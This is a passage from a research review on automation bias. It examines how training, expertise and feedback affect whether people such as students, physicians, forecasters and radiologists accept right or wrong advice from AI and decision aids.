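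Experience of one kind of failure also seems to protect people mainly against that kind. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used the same simulator with 24 students, one of whom was later excluded. During practice, half of the students used an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the rest used one that detected them all. All the students had been warned that the aid might fail. At the first missed alarm in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. At the second missed alarm, the first group's rate fell to 22%, so a single missed alarm in the main session had taught them about as much as the practice had taught the others.

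The aid's last diagnosis in that session was wrong, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but apparently did not monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. In the targeting cell, a captain who had practised on trucks that the aid misclassified might check its classifications more carefully but still miss a launcher that it never flagged.

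The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

The Berlin results support the claim if "prevented" means eliminated, since two students who had seen the aid fail still made an error by following it. But the claim is too strong if it means that training has no effect.

Practice with failures can work only if people find out that the aid has failed. In the simulator, they found out because the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair or the experimenter told them which faults they had missed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested people with and without such feedback. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five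 minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. After each conversation, the students learned whether their final answer was correct. A second experiment left out this feedback.

Across the experiments with feedback, people came to rely on a consistently right model 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they relied on the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Years of using an aid may therefore teach an officer little about its errors if nobody tells the officer what the targets turned out to be.

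### Lessons about AI

Most AI-literacy training takes the form of courses and leaflets, which are cheaper than simulators. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text on 36 final-year pupils at Estonian schools. Half of the pupils, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction. All then worked through eight maths puzzles alongside ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong.

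Pupils who had read the full text adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group. With so few pupils, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The text had a clearer effect on right answers. Pupils who had read it rejected 36.8% of them, compared with 19.1% in the other group. They had become more sceptical of ChatGPT in general, and they accepted right answers only 14 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points in the other group. They nevertheless felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely.

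Puppart and Aru found that pupils who deliberated longer adopted fewer of ChatGPT's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. The pupils saw ChatGPT's answer before giving their own, so the experiment measures acceptance of advice and cannot show how many changed their minds.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. In one, reading a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. In the other, a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Such a warning tells people when to doubt the software, which a general account of its weaknesses may not.

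Practice in judging answers may help more than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, the pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a useful answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts. For half of the problems, these prompts left out important information.

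Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer of these incomplete prompts than pupils who had not (51.5% against 66.7%), but accepted complete prompts about as often. When they accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They also distinguished better between the two kinds of prompt when judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Puppart and Aru's text did not produce this selectivity.

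But the workshop's clearest effect was on checking. Clerc and colleagues did not measure how often pupils gave up a right answer of their own for a wrong one from the chatbot, although those who had attended got modestly higher scores on the problems. The comparison was also not randomised, because they assigned whole classes according to the timetable. They excluded 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test, and the 116 who remained may have differed in ability or motivation as well as in training. The test came after two days, which is too soon to show much about whether the habit lasts.

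### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Doctors have been tested after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

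Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect how physicians handled the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about 28 points.

Doctors in the trial lost 14 points when given bad advice, even after 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have lost more.

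The drop may not all be automation bias, either. Physicians in the flawed group received wrong advice on three cases, but they also missed the good advice that the other group received. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, indicates how much good advice helps. Among 58 trained physicians, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If the physicians in the flawed group had recognised all three errors and relied on their own unaided reasoning, scoring 42.6% on those cases and 84.9% on the rest, they would have averaged about 64%, less than the 73.3% they achieved. The two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a large drop could occur even if nobody followed wrong advice.

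The companion trial also found too little deference. The language model working alone outscored the trained physicians who could consult it by 11.5 percentage points, so they were failing to use some of its good advice. That trial also had no untrained group. To isolate the effect of a course, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it before or after the test, and give both groups the same mixture of right advice, wrong advice and no advice.

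## National-security forecasters: why experts discount advice

The physicians in the companion trial failed to use some of a language model's good advice, and professional forecasters seem to do the same. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national-security professionals with 301 members of the public and found that the professionals gave advice less weight. When the advice appeared to come from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's. But the professionals also gave little weight to human advice, and skilled people often should give advice less weight than beginners do.

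### Four questions

A government employee sent the survey to email lists about national security, and most of the professionals who answered were government staff or contractors. The public sample came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events, then saw advice and could revise their answers. More accurate forecasts earned more entries in a prize raffle.

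The advice on the three events came from forecasters in a public tournament, and the advice on the photograph was the average guess of earlier participants. Some participants read that the numbers came from an algorithm, and others read that the same numbers came from people.

| Question | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the person in the photograph | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | – |
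| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will the UK formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. In the version that Logg and colleagues used, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome.

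Across the four questions, the professionals gave advice less weight than the public did, by 0.60 standard deviations. Their weight of advice was also below the roughly 0.3 typical of such experiments.

### Algorithms in particular, or all advice

Members of the public gave more weight to a number when they thought an algorithm had produced it, while the professionals gave it little weight whatever its source. The gap between the groups was widest for algorithmic advice only because the public favoured algorithms. The West Point cadets also switched less often than the public, whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst.

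Participants who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm is took less advice from both sources. The professionals were not significantly more certain than the public, and the difference in how much weight the two groups gave advice remained after Logg and colleagues adjusted for certainty.

The evidence that discounting made the professionals less accurate is weaker. With human advice, the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, and with algorithmic advice the public's were better. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm. But the advice had an average Brier score of 0.68 on the three events, worse than the 0.50 a person would have scored by answering 50% every time. On the sanctions question, moving toward the advice made anyone whose first estimate was above 12% less accurate. The public's advantage must therefore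 have come from the other two events or from better first estimates, and the analysis does not adjust for the accuracy of first estimates.

The professionals' skill is also unclear. They rated how often they forecast at work at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (multiple times a day), compared with 2.3 for the public. These ratings measure practice, and the study did not separately test forecasting skill. Only two of the four questions were about geopolitics, and the main analysis pools all four.

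### Baseball fans and a simple rule

An experiment from the 1980s gave a similar result with a rule of known accuracy. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes the experiment, which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) reported in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*. The researchers quizzed people on the rules of baseball, then asked them which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Participants saw each player's batting statistics and his team's position in the standings, and the researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time.

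People who had done badly on the quiz followed the rule more often and picked more winners than those who had done well, who were more confident. Unlike the national-security professionals, the high scorers knew how accurate the advice was, so ignorance cannot explain why they rejected it. But knowing the rules of baseball is different from knowing how the award's voters think, so they may have had little relevant expertise to justify their confidence.

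### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose that a person and an aid both estimate the number of vehicles in a convoy. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The person's errors have a standard deviation of σₚ and the aid's have a standard deviation of σₐ. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the error variance of the final estimate is:

$$V = (1-w)^2\sigma_p^2 + w^2\sigma_a^2$$

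A larger *w* removes more of the person's error but adds more of the aid's. The variance is lowest where these effects balance:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

So the best weight to give the advice is the person's own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), John Bates and Clive Granger introduced this method in 1969, and the combined estimate's error variance is no greater than that of the better estimate alone.

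If the aid's errors have a standard deviation of 10 vehicles and a novice's errors have a standard deviation of 20, the novice should give the advice a weight of 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. An expert whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 should give it a weight of 0.5. The table shows the error variance at different weights.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
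| Novice | 400 | 260 | 125 | 80 |
| Expert | 100 | 68 | 50 | 68 |

An expert who gives the advice a weight of only 0.2 has an error variance of 68 instead of 50. This is a mistake, but the same weight would increase the novice's error much more. A difference in weight between experts and novices is therefore not in itself evidence of bias.

By this formula, the professionals would be right to give the advice a weight of less than 0.3 only if its error variance were more than 2.3 times that of their own forecasts. That is hard to believe of an average of many tournament forecasts, because averaging cancels out much of the individual error. However, the formula is only a rough guide for probabilities.

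Lay people also give advice too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues offered 671 people estimates either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people. The best weights were about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm, but participants used 0.24 and 0.34. The professionals may therefore have shared a common tendency to discount advice, but to a greater degree.

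A person and an aid will often make the same mistakes, for example when both work from the same blurred image. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_p^2 - \rho\sigma_p\sigma_a}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\sigma_p\sigma_a}$$

When the expert and the aid are equally accurate, the best weight is still 0.5, but using it improves accuracy less. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the lowest possible variance is 90. Giving the advice a weight of only 0.2 raises the variance to 93.6, so discounting the advice loses very little accuracy.

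An expert who is better than the aid may be right to ignore it. If the standard deviation of the aid's errors is 20 and that of the expert's is 10, the best weight on the aid's advice is 0.2 when their errors are independent and 0 when the correlation is 0.5. At higher correlations the weight is negative, so the expert should move away from the advice. According to *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026), negative weights can be unstable, and shared error is difficult to estimate from a limited number of past cases.

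The best weight also rises as the aid improves. If a new version halves the aid's standard deviation to 5, the best weight on independent advice is 0.8, which would reduce the variance to 20. An expert who keeps the weight at 0.2 would only reduce it from 68 to 65. Experts who were roughly right to be sceptical of an old aid can therefore lose most of the benefit of a new one if they remain as sceptical.

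In practice, people have to guess how their accuracy compares with the aid's. A theoretical analysis in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* found that people who judge the difference in ability perfectly do best by weighting the two estimates accordingly, but those who misjudge it badly enough can do better by averaging them.

### Why experts might give too little

Experts may discount advice because they have information the aid lacks. An intelligence analyst, for instance, may know of a private conversation between ministers. If this is why experts discount advice, we would expect them to override it mainly when it is wrong, and to stop discounting it when an experimenter limits them to the information the aid used.

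But people also favour their own estimates for other reasons. In an experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged other people's estimates when combining them, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases. Neither access to their own reasons nor a belief that they were better judges adequately explained the difference.

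Overconfidence is the explanation with the best experimental support. Sieck and Arkes asked students to predict whether people favoured physician-assisted suicide, using five facts about each person. The students could click a button to consult an equation that predicted 77% of cases correctly. In a preliminary check without the equation, students were right less than 60% of the time.

Before the main test, Sieck and Arkes showed half of the students how far their confidence exceeded their accuracy and asked them several questions about the gap. These students consulted the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the others. Their final answers matched it more often (87% against 78%) and were more often right (68% against 64%). In an earlier experiment, just telling students whether each answer was right had failed to reduce overconfidence.

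The students who had not received the feedback estimated afterwards that they had been right in 61% of the cases where they contradicted the equation, but Sieck and Arkes' figures imply that they were right in only about 25%. The equation was right about 75% of the time whether they agreed with it or not, so they had no apparent ability to tell when it was wrong.

The experiment shows that overconfidence can cause people to neglect an aid, but its participants were undergraduates. The evidence for professionals is correlational. Sieck and Arkes cite a study in which financial analysts who were more confident before a forecasting task relied less on an aid during it.

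Professional identity could also lead experts to reject an aid they know to be better. Sieck and Arkes suggest that auditors may consider rating bonds their duty and feel that leaving it to an equation would be neglecting that duty. If so, correcting experts' confidence should do little to make them use the aid. They should also resist advice more on professional questions than on others where they are equally skilled. Logg and colleagues' survey included both kinds of question, but a fair comparison would require a measure of skill on each.

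Accountability might make experts either more or less likely to follow advice. An analyst who expects blame for a bad forecast may insist on her own judgement, or may follow the aid so that she can blame it later. Accountability probably had little direct influence on the professionals in Logg and colleagues' study, who had only raffle entries at stake, although they could have brought habits from work.

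Neumann et al. (2021) cite earlier research in which a related pressure, paying people for accuracy, made them use a decision rule less and predict less accurately. To isolate the effect of accountability, an experimenter could require some experts to justify every override, others to justify every agreement, and the rest to justify nothing. If accountability causes experts to discount advice, the three groups should weight the same advice differently even when they are equally skilled and confident.

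### Self-rated experts

Many recent experiments ask people how expert they consider themselves instead of testing them, which makes it hard to distinguish skill from confidence.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each question had two good options and several poor ones, and the AI's advice was always sound. The researchers counted as experts the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest. When the AI advised on every question, these experts switched to its recommendation in 38.2% of the last two decisions, compared with 73.4% for everyone else.

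Many of these refusals did no harm, because the participant had already chosen one good option and the AI recommended the other. But the self-rated experts also rejected advice that would have helped. When their first choice was poor, they accepted the AI's recommendation 56.7% of the time early in the session and 41.4% later, though this drop could be due to chance.

Another group used an AI that gave no advice on two questions chosen at random, although participants read that it would make recommendations when its input was likely to help. In the last two decisions, when the AI gave advice again, self-rated experts accepted 53.3% of its recommendations, about 15 percentage points more than self-rated experts whose AI had always given advice. The other participants accepted 68.1%, about five points less than their counterparts whose AI had always given advice.

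Wolczynski and colleagues propose that repeatedly weighing an AI's advice against one's own opinion is tiring, and that confident users get a rest when the AI abstains. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort with the AI that abstained. But the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

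Wolczynski and colleagues also checked whether self-ratings simply reflected skill by replacing them with the accuracy of people's first answers. Accuracy did not predict who would respond well to abstention, and they conclude that belief in one's competence matters here, rather than competence itself. The result covers only responses to abstention, so skill may still affect whether people accept advice in general. Because the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment also could not test whether self-rated experts would be better at resisting it.

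In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. An exploratory analysis suggested that here too, people who rated themselves less expert in investing were more easily swayed by the AI. But the researchers had chosen stocks that were about equally good investments, so neither moving toward the AI's ranking nor resisting it showed better judgment.

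### Tutors and quiz players

Experience does not guarantee skill either. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 novices recruited online. After a short lesson on how to praise students effectively, both groups judged whether examples of praise met the standard. Without AI, the tutors had no measurable advantage. They were right 69.6% of the time, and the novices were right 71.4% of the time.

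Participants also judged examples with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues' count of over-reliance includes mistakes that people would have made anyway, so comparing it with error rates on similar examples without AI gives a fairer measure of the AI's influence. The table shows the results when the AI gave its verdict without an explanation.

| Errors | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
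|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| When the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |

Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 14 points and the novices' by 22. Right advice lowered it by about 5 points for tutors and 9 for novices. The AI affected the tutors less in both directions, as would happen if they trusted it less but were no better at spotting its mistakes. Since the AI was usually right, they gained less from it overall. However, the difference in gains was not statistically significant, and the tutors were also much younger than the novices, averaging 22 years old compared with 39.

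Experts in another competition used AI much more willingly. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. For one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI suggestion and 81.7% for the teams' final answers.

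Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion 3.9% of the time, while teams that started with a right answer abandoned it for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues also report that teams adopted correct suggestions in 94.4% of cases, which implies that they failed to adopt 5.6%. By either figure, teams failed to adopt correct suggestions more often than they switched to wrong ones, though both errors were uncommon.

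These players had good reasons to accept help. The question writers had tried to stump both people and AI, and in about half of the cases the team had no answer or little confidence in the one it had. In those cases the players took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. They also saw how each AI performed over several rounds, which the national-security professionals could not do. The players were much less open to correction when one AI repeated their own wrong answer, failing to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

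With another type of question, the players often trusted the AI for too long. An AI could answer these questions without the team's approval, and an early mistake lost the team points, but the team could silence it for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues calculated that 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came later than they should have. The same experts could therefore rely on an AI too little when they had their own answer and too much when they had to decide in advance whether to let it act.

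The tournament had no novice teams, so it cannot show whether expertise made the players more or less receptive to AI advice. Among the nine teams, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. Teams of middling ability had the best balance between ignoring good advice and following bad advice, while one of the strongest teams used the AI too little and one of the weakest relied on it too much. Nine teams are too few to establish a pattern, and a better test would use professionals, such as radiologists, whose unaided accuracy researchers can measure case by case.

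## Radiologists given wrong AI readings

Radiologists differ widely in experience, and researchers can check their readings against a reference answer. In most studies so far, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI readings better than beginners did, but their accuracy could still drop a lot. Years of practice were much less useful for predicting which radiologists would read more accurately with AI.

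### Fifty mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers simulated the system, so they could decide when it would be wrong. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step in a patient's care. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

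The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
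| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience reduced the loss of accuracy, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong AI suggestions.

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so the very experienced radiologists seem to have been more selective than the national-security professionals, who discounted all advice. The inexperienced radiologists' scores are about what we would expect if they had accepted 80% of suggestions, whether right or wrong.

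However, the very experienced radiologists gained little by being selective. If the percentages cover the 40 test mammograms, these radiologists were right on about 71% of them, and the inexperienced radiologists on about 62%. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70%.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. Suppose that the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 45% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, and the very experienced 70%. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and the gap between the groups would reflect skill at reading mammograms instead of resistance to bad advice.

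The experiment also included only five very experienced radiologists, who made a total of 60 decisions with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice, so its figures may not apply to software in clinical use.

### Predicting who gains from AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, compared readings with and without AI. They analysed data from 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of 15 chest conditions from X-rays. 107 of the radiologists read 30 cases with a real AI model's predictions and 30 different cases without them. The other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways.

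Yu and colleagues scored each estimate by its distance from a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. They defined a radiologist's gain from AI as the drop in this error. Individual gains ranged from about −1.3 to 1.4 points, so AI made some radiologists less accurate. When they split the radiologists at the median gain and adjusted for measurement error, the upper group's error had fallen by 0.47 points and the lower group's had risen by 0.36. A perfect predictor of gain would have sorted the radiologists into these two groups in advance.

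Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI assistance. Their model used three facts about each radiologist: whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools. Radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. None of the three facts predicted the overall gain on its own either. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so experience could still have a modest effect. The question about AI tools was also a much cruder measure of AI exposure than Horowitz and Kahn's index.

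Yu and colleagues also tested whether skill predicted the gain, using each radiologist's error without AI. This comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose that a radiologist's true error without AI is *u*, and luck on a particular set of cases adds *e*. With AI, her true error is *a*, and luck adds *f*. Then:

$$\text{measured error without AI} = u + e$$

$$\text{measured gain} = (u + e) - (a + f)$$

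The same *e* appears in both lines, so a radiologist who has bad luck without AI will seem both less skilled and more helped by the AI, even if the AI makes no difference to her performance. Yu and colleagues avoided this by split sampling, which measures skill on one set of cases and gain on another. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of error without AI was associated with about 0.36 points more gain. With separate cases, the relation was no longer statistically significant.

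The AI's accuracy was a better predictor. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference probability, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points. For pneumonia and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces), however, less accurate predictions were associated with better results.

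### An older aid that hindered the strongest readers

The idea that computer aids help weak readers but not strong ones predates current AI. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 50 radiologists, breast clinicians and radiographers read 180 mammograms twice, once with software that marked suspicious areas and once without. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. The original researchers had found no significant average effect of the software.

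Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average hid opposite effects. They measured readers' skill and cancers' difficulty from readings made without the software. A reader's skill was the share of cancers they sent for further tests minus the share of healthy cases they sent, and a cancer's difficulty was based on how many readers missed it. The software raised the 44 weaker readers' detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six strongest readers' detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points.

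The software had correctly marked only four of those 15 cancers. The strongest readers had found about 40% of them unaided, so they could do worse with the software if they took the absence of a mark as reassurance, which would be an error of omission. But when Povyakalo and colleagues analysed the correctly marked cancers and the others separately, they found no significant effect on detection in either group, so this explanation remains unproven.

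The loss itself is also uncertain. It amounts to about 13 of 89 decisions by six people, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after seeing where the effects appeared. They also identified the strongest readers from the same unaided readings that they then compared with the aided ones. Some of those six had probably been lucky and would have done worse the second time with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter because skill and cancer detection were not significantly correlated (p = 0.08), but that is weak reassurance. Split sampling would have dealt with the problem.

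### How both results can hold

Dratsch and colleagues found a large difference between experience groups and Yu and colleagues found almost none, partly because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured net gain, which combines the benefit of good predictions with the harm of bad ones. A beginner who follows nearly everything may gain a lot from the good predictions, lose it to the bad ones, and end up with the same net gain as a veteran who ignores the AI. Their data also included only 371 predictions that were off by more than 80 points, compared with 176,130 that were within 20, so resisting bad advice could do little to change a radiologist's overall score. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, three suggestions in ten were wrong.

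Group averages can also differ even when individual scores are hard to predict. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' scores had a standard deviation of 14.0 points, and the moderately experienced radiologists' 11.6. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen moderately experienced radiologist would outscore a randomly chosen inexperienced one only about 61% of the time, compared with about 94% for a very experienced radiologist. Yu and colleagues divided their sample at six years, which puts someone with seven years of practice in the same group as someone with 30. That would blur an advantage that appears only after long practice.

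Other studies of average gains have found different effects of seniority. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, AI raised the share of cancers detected by 4.7 percentage points for junior residents and 8.7 for senior residents, but the 2-point rise for consultants was not statistically significant. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the experience groups it compared had only one reader.

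Studies of language models have had similarly mixed results. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-level physicians improved from 42% to 69% and senior ones from 59% to 83%, which are nearly equal gains. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, by contrast, physicians at different experience levels no longer differed significantly once they had a model's suggestions, but the study had only seven physicians at each level and five cases.

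Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate how well experience protects radiologists from wrong AI advice in practice. The wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment were planted, while Yu and colleagues' AI made its own mistakes. A planted error can fall on an easy image, where an experienced radiologist has a good chance of noticing it. Natural errors often fall on images that people also find difficult. In Povyakalo and colleagues' data, the cancers that the average reader tended to miss were also harder for the strongest readers and for the software.

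Natural AI errors can still harm readers' performance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which ten readers used a commercial AI product. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less intently when the AI was on. For healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared more with AI than without it (39% against 21%).

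Finally, experience is different from skill. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who were more accurate without AI were usually still more accurate with it, though they did not reliably benefit more or less from it than others. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment may have scored higher under wrong advice partly because they were more accurate to begin with.

### Newer tests of wrong advice

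A small experiment from Munich comes closest to separating radiologists' skill from their resistance to AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software's actual output included a false alarm.

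| Experience | Called the location certainly normal, without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a year or so in neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the three groups had judged these locations almost identically, so a difference in skill on the same images cannot easily explain why they reacted differently to the false alarms. The beginners also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times with AI and 9 times without it.

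However, the beginners had the most to gain from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI, while the other groups found nearly all of them without it. Kim and colleagues had only three radiologists in each group, so one unusually trusting beginner could account for much of the difference. The software also missed no aneurysms in these scans, so the experiment did not test errors of omission.

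Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Even an experienced radiologist may therefore follow the AI in her recommendation without changing her own opinion of the image.

A more recent experiment found an even sharper divide between junior and senior trainees. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each resident saw some estimates that matched expert opinion and some designed to contradict it. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate matched expert opinion and 45.3% when it didn't. Among residents in their fourth and fifth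 years, who had completed a placement in breast imaging, the figure barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

Four or five years of training probably does not protect people completely, since radiologists with more than 15 years of experience lost 37 points in the mammography experiment. The bad estimates given to the residents were probably easier to spot, because they differed from the good ones by at least 33 percentage points and the residents read a written account of the scan instead of interpreting an image. Someone who knew what the described features meant could see that the estimate did not fit. The advanced residents did notice, and gave the bad estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the junior residents.

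Evidence from pathology is harder to interpret. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with a working AI model. On average, their estimates were closer to the truth with AI. But on whether the percentage was above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA tests, specialists went from right to wrong in line with the AI in 38 cases and from wrong to right in 29.

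Specialists with more than 15 years of practice relied on the AI less than those with under five, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, though only two of the 28 specialists had under five years. The measure covers both right and wrong advice, so it does not show that the more experienced specialists were better at rejecting mistakes. It also counts movement away from the advice as reliance. For example, a pathologist who first estimates 30%, then sees advice of 40% and answers 20%, scores 0.33. The less experienced specialists may therefore have scored higher because their estimates were less consistent over the two weeks.

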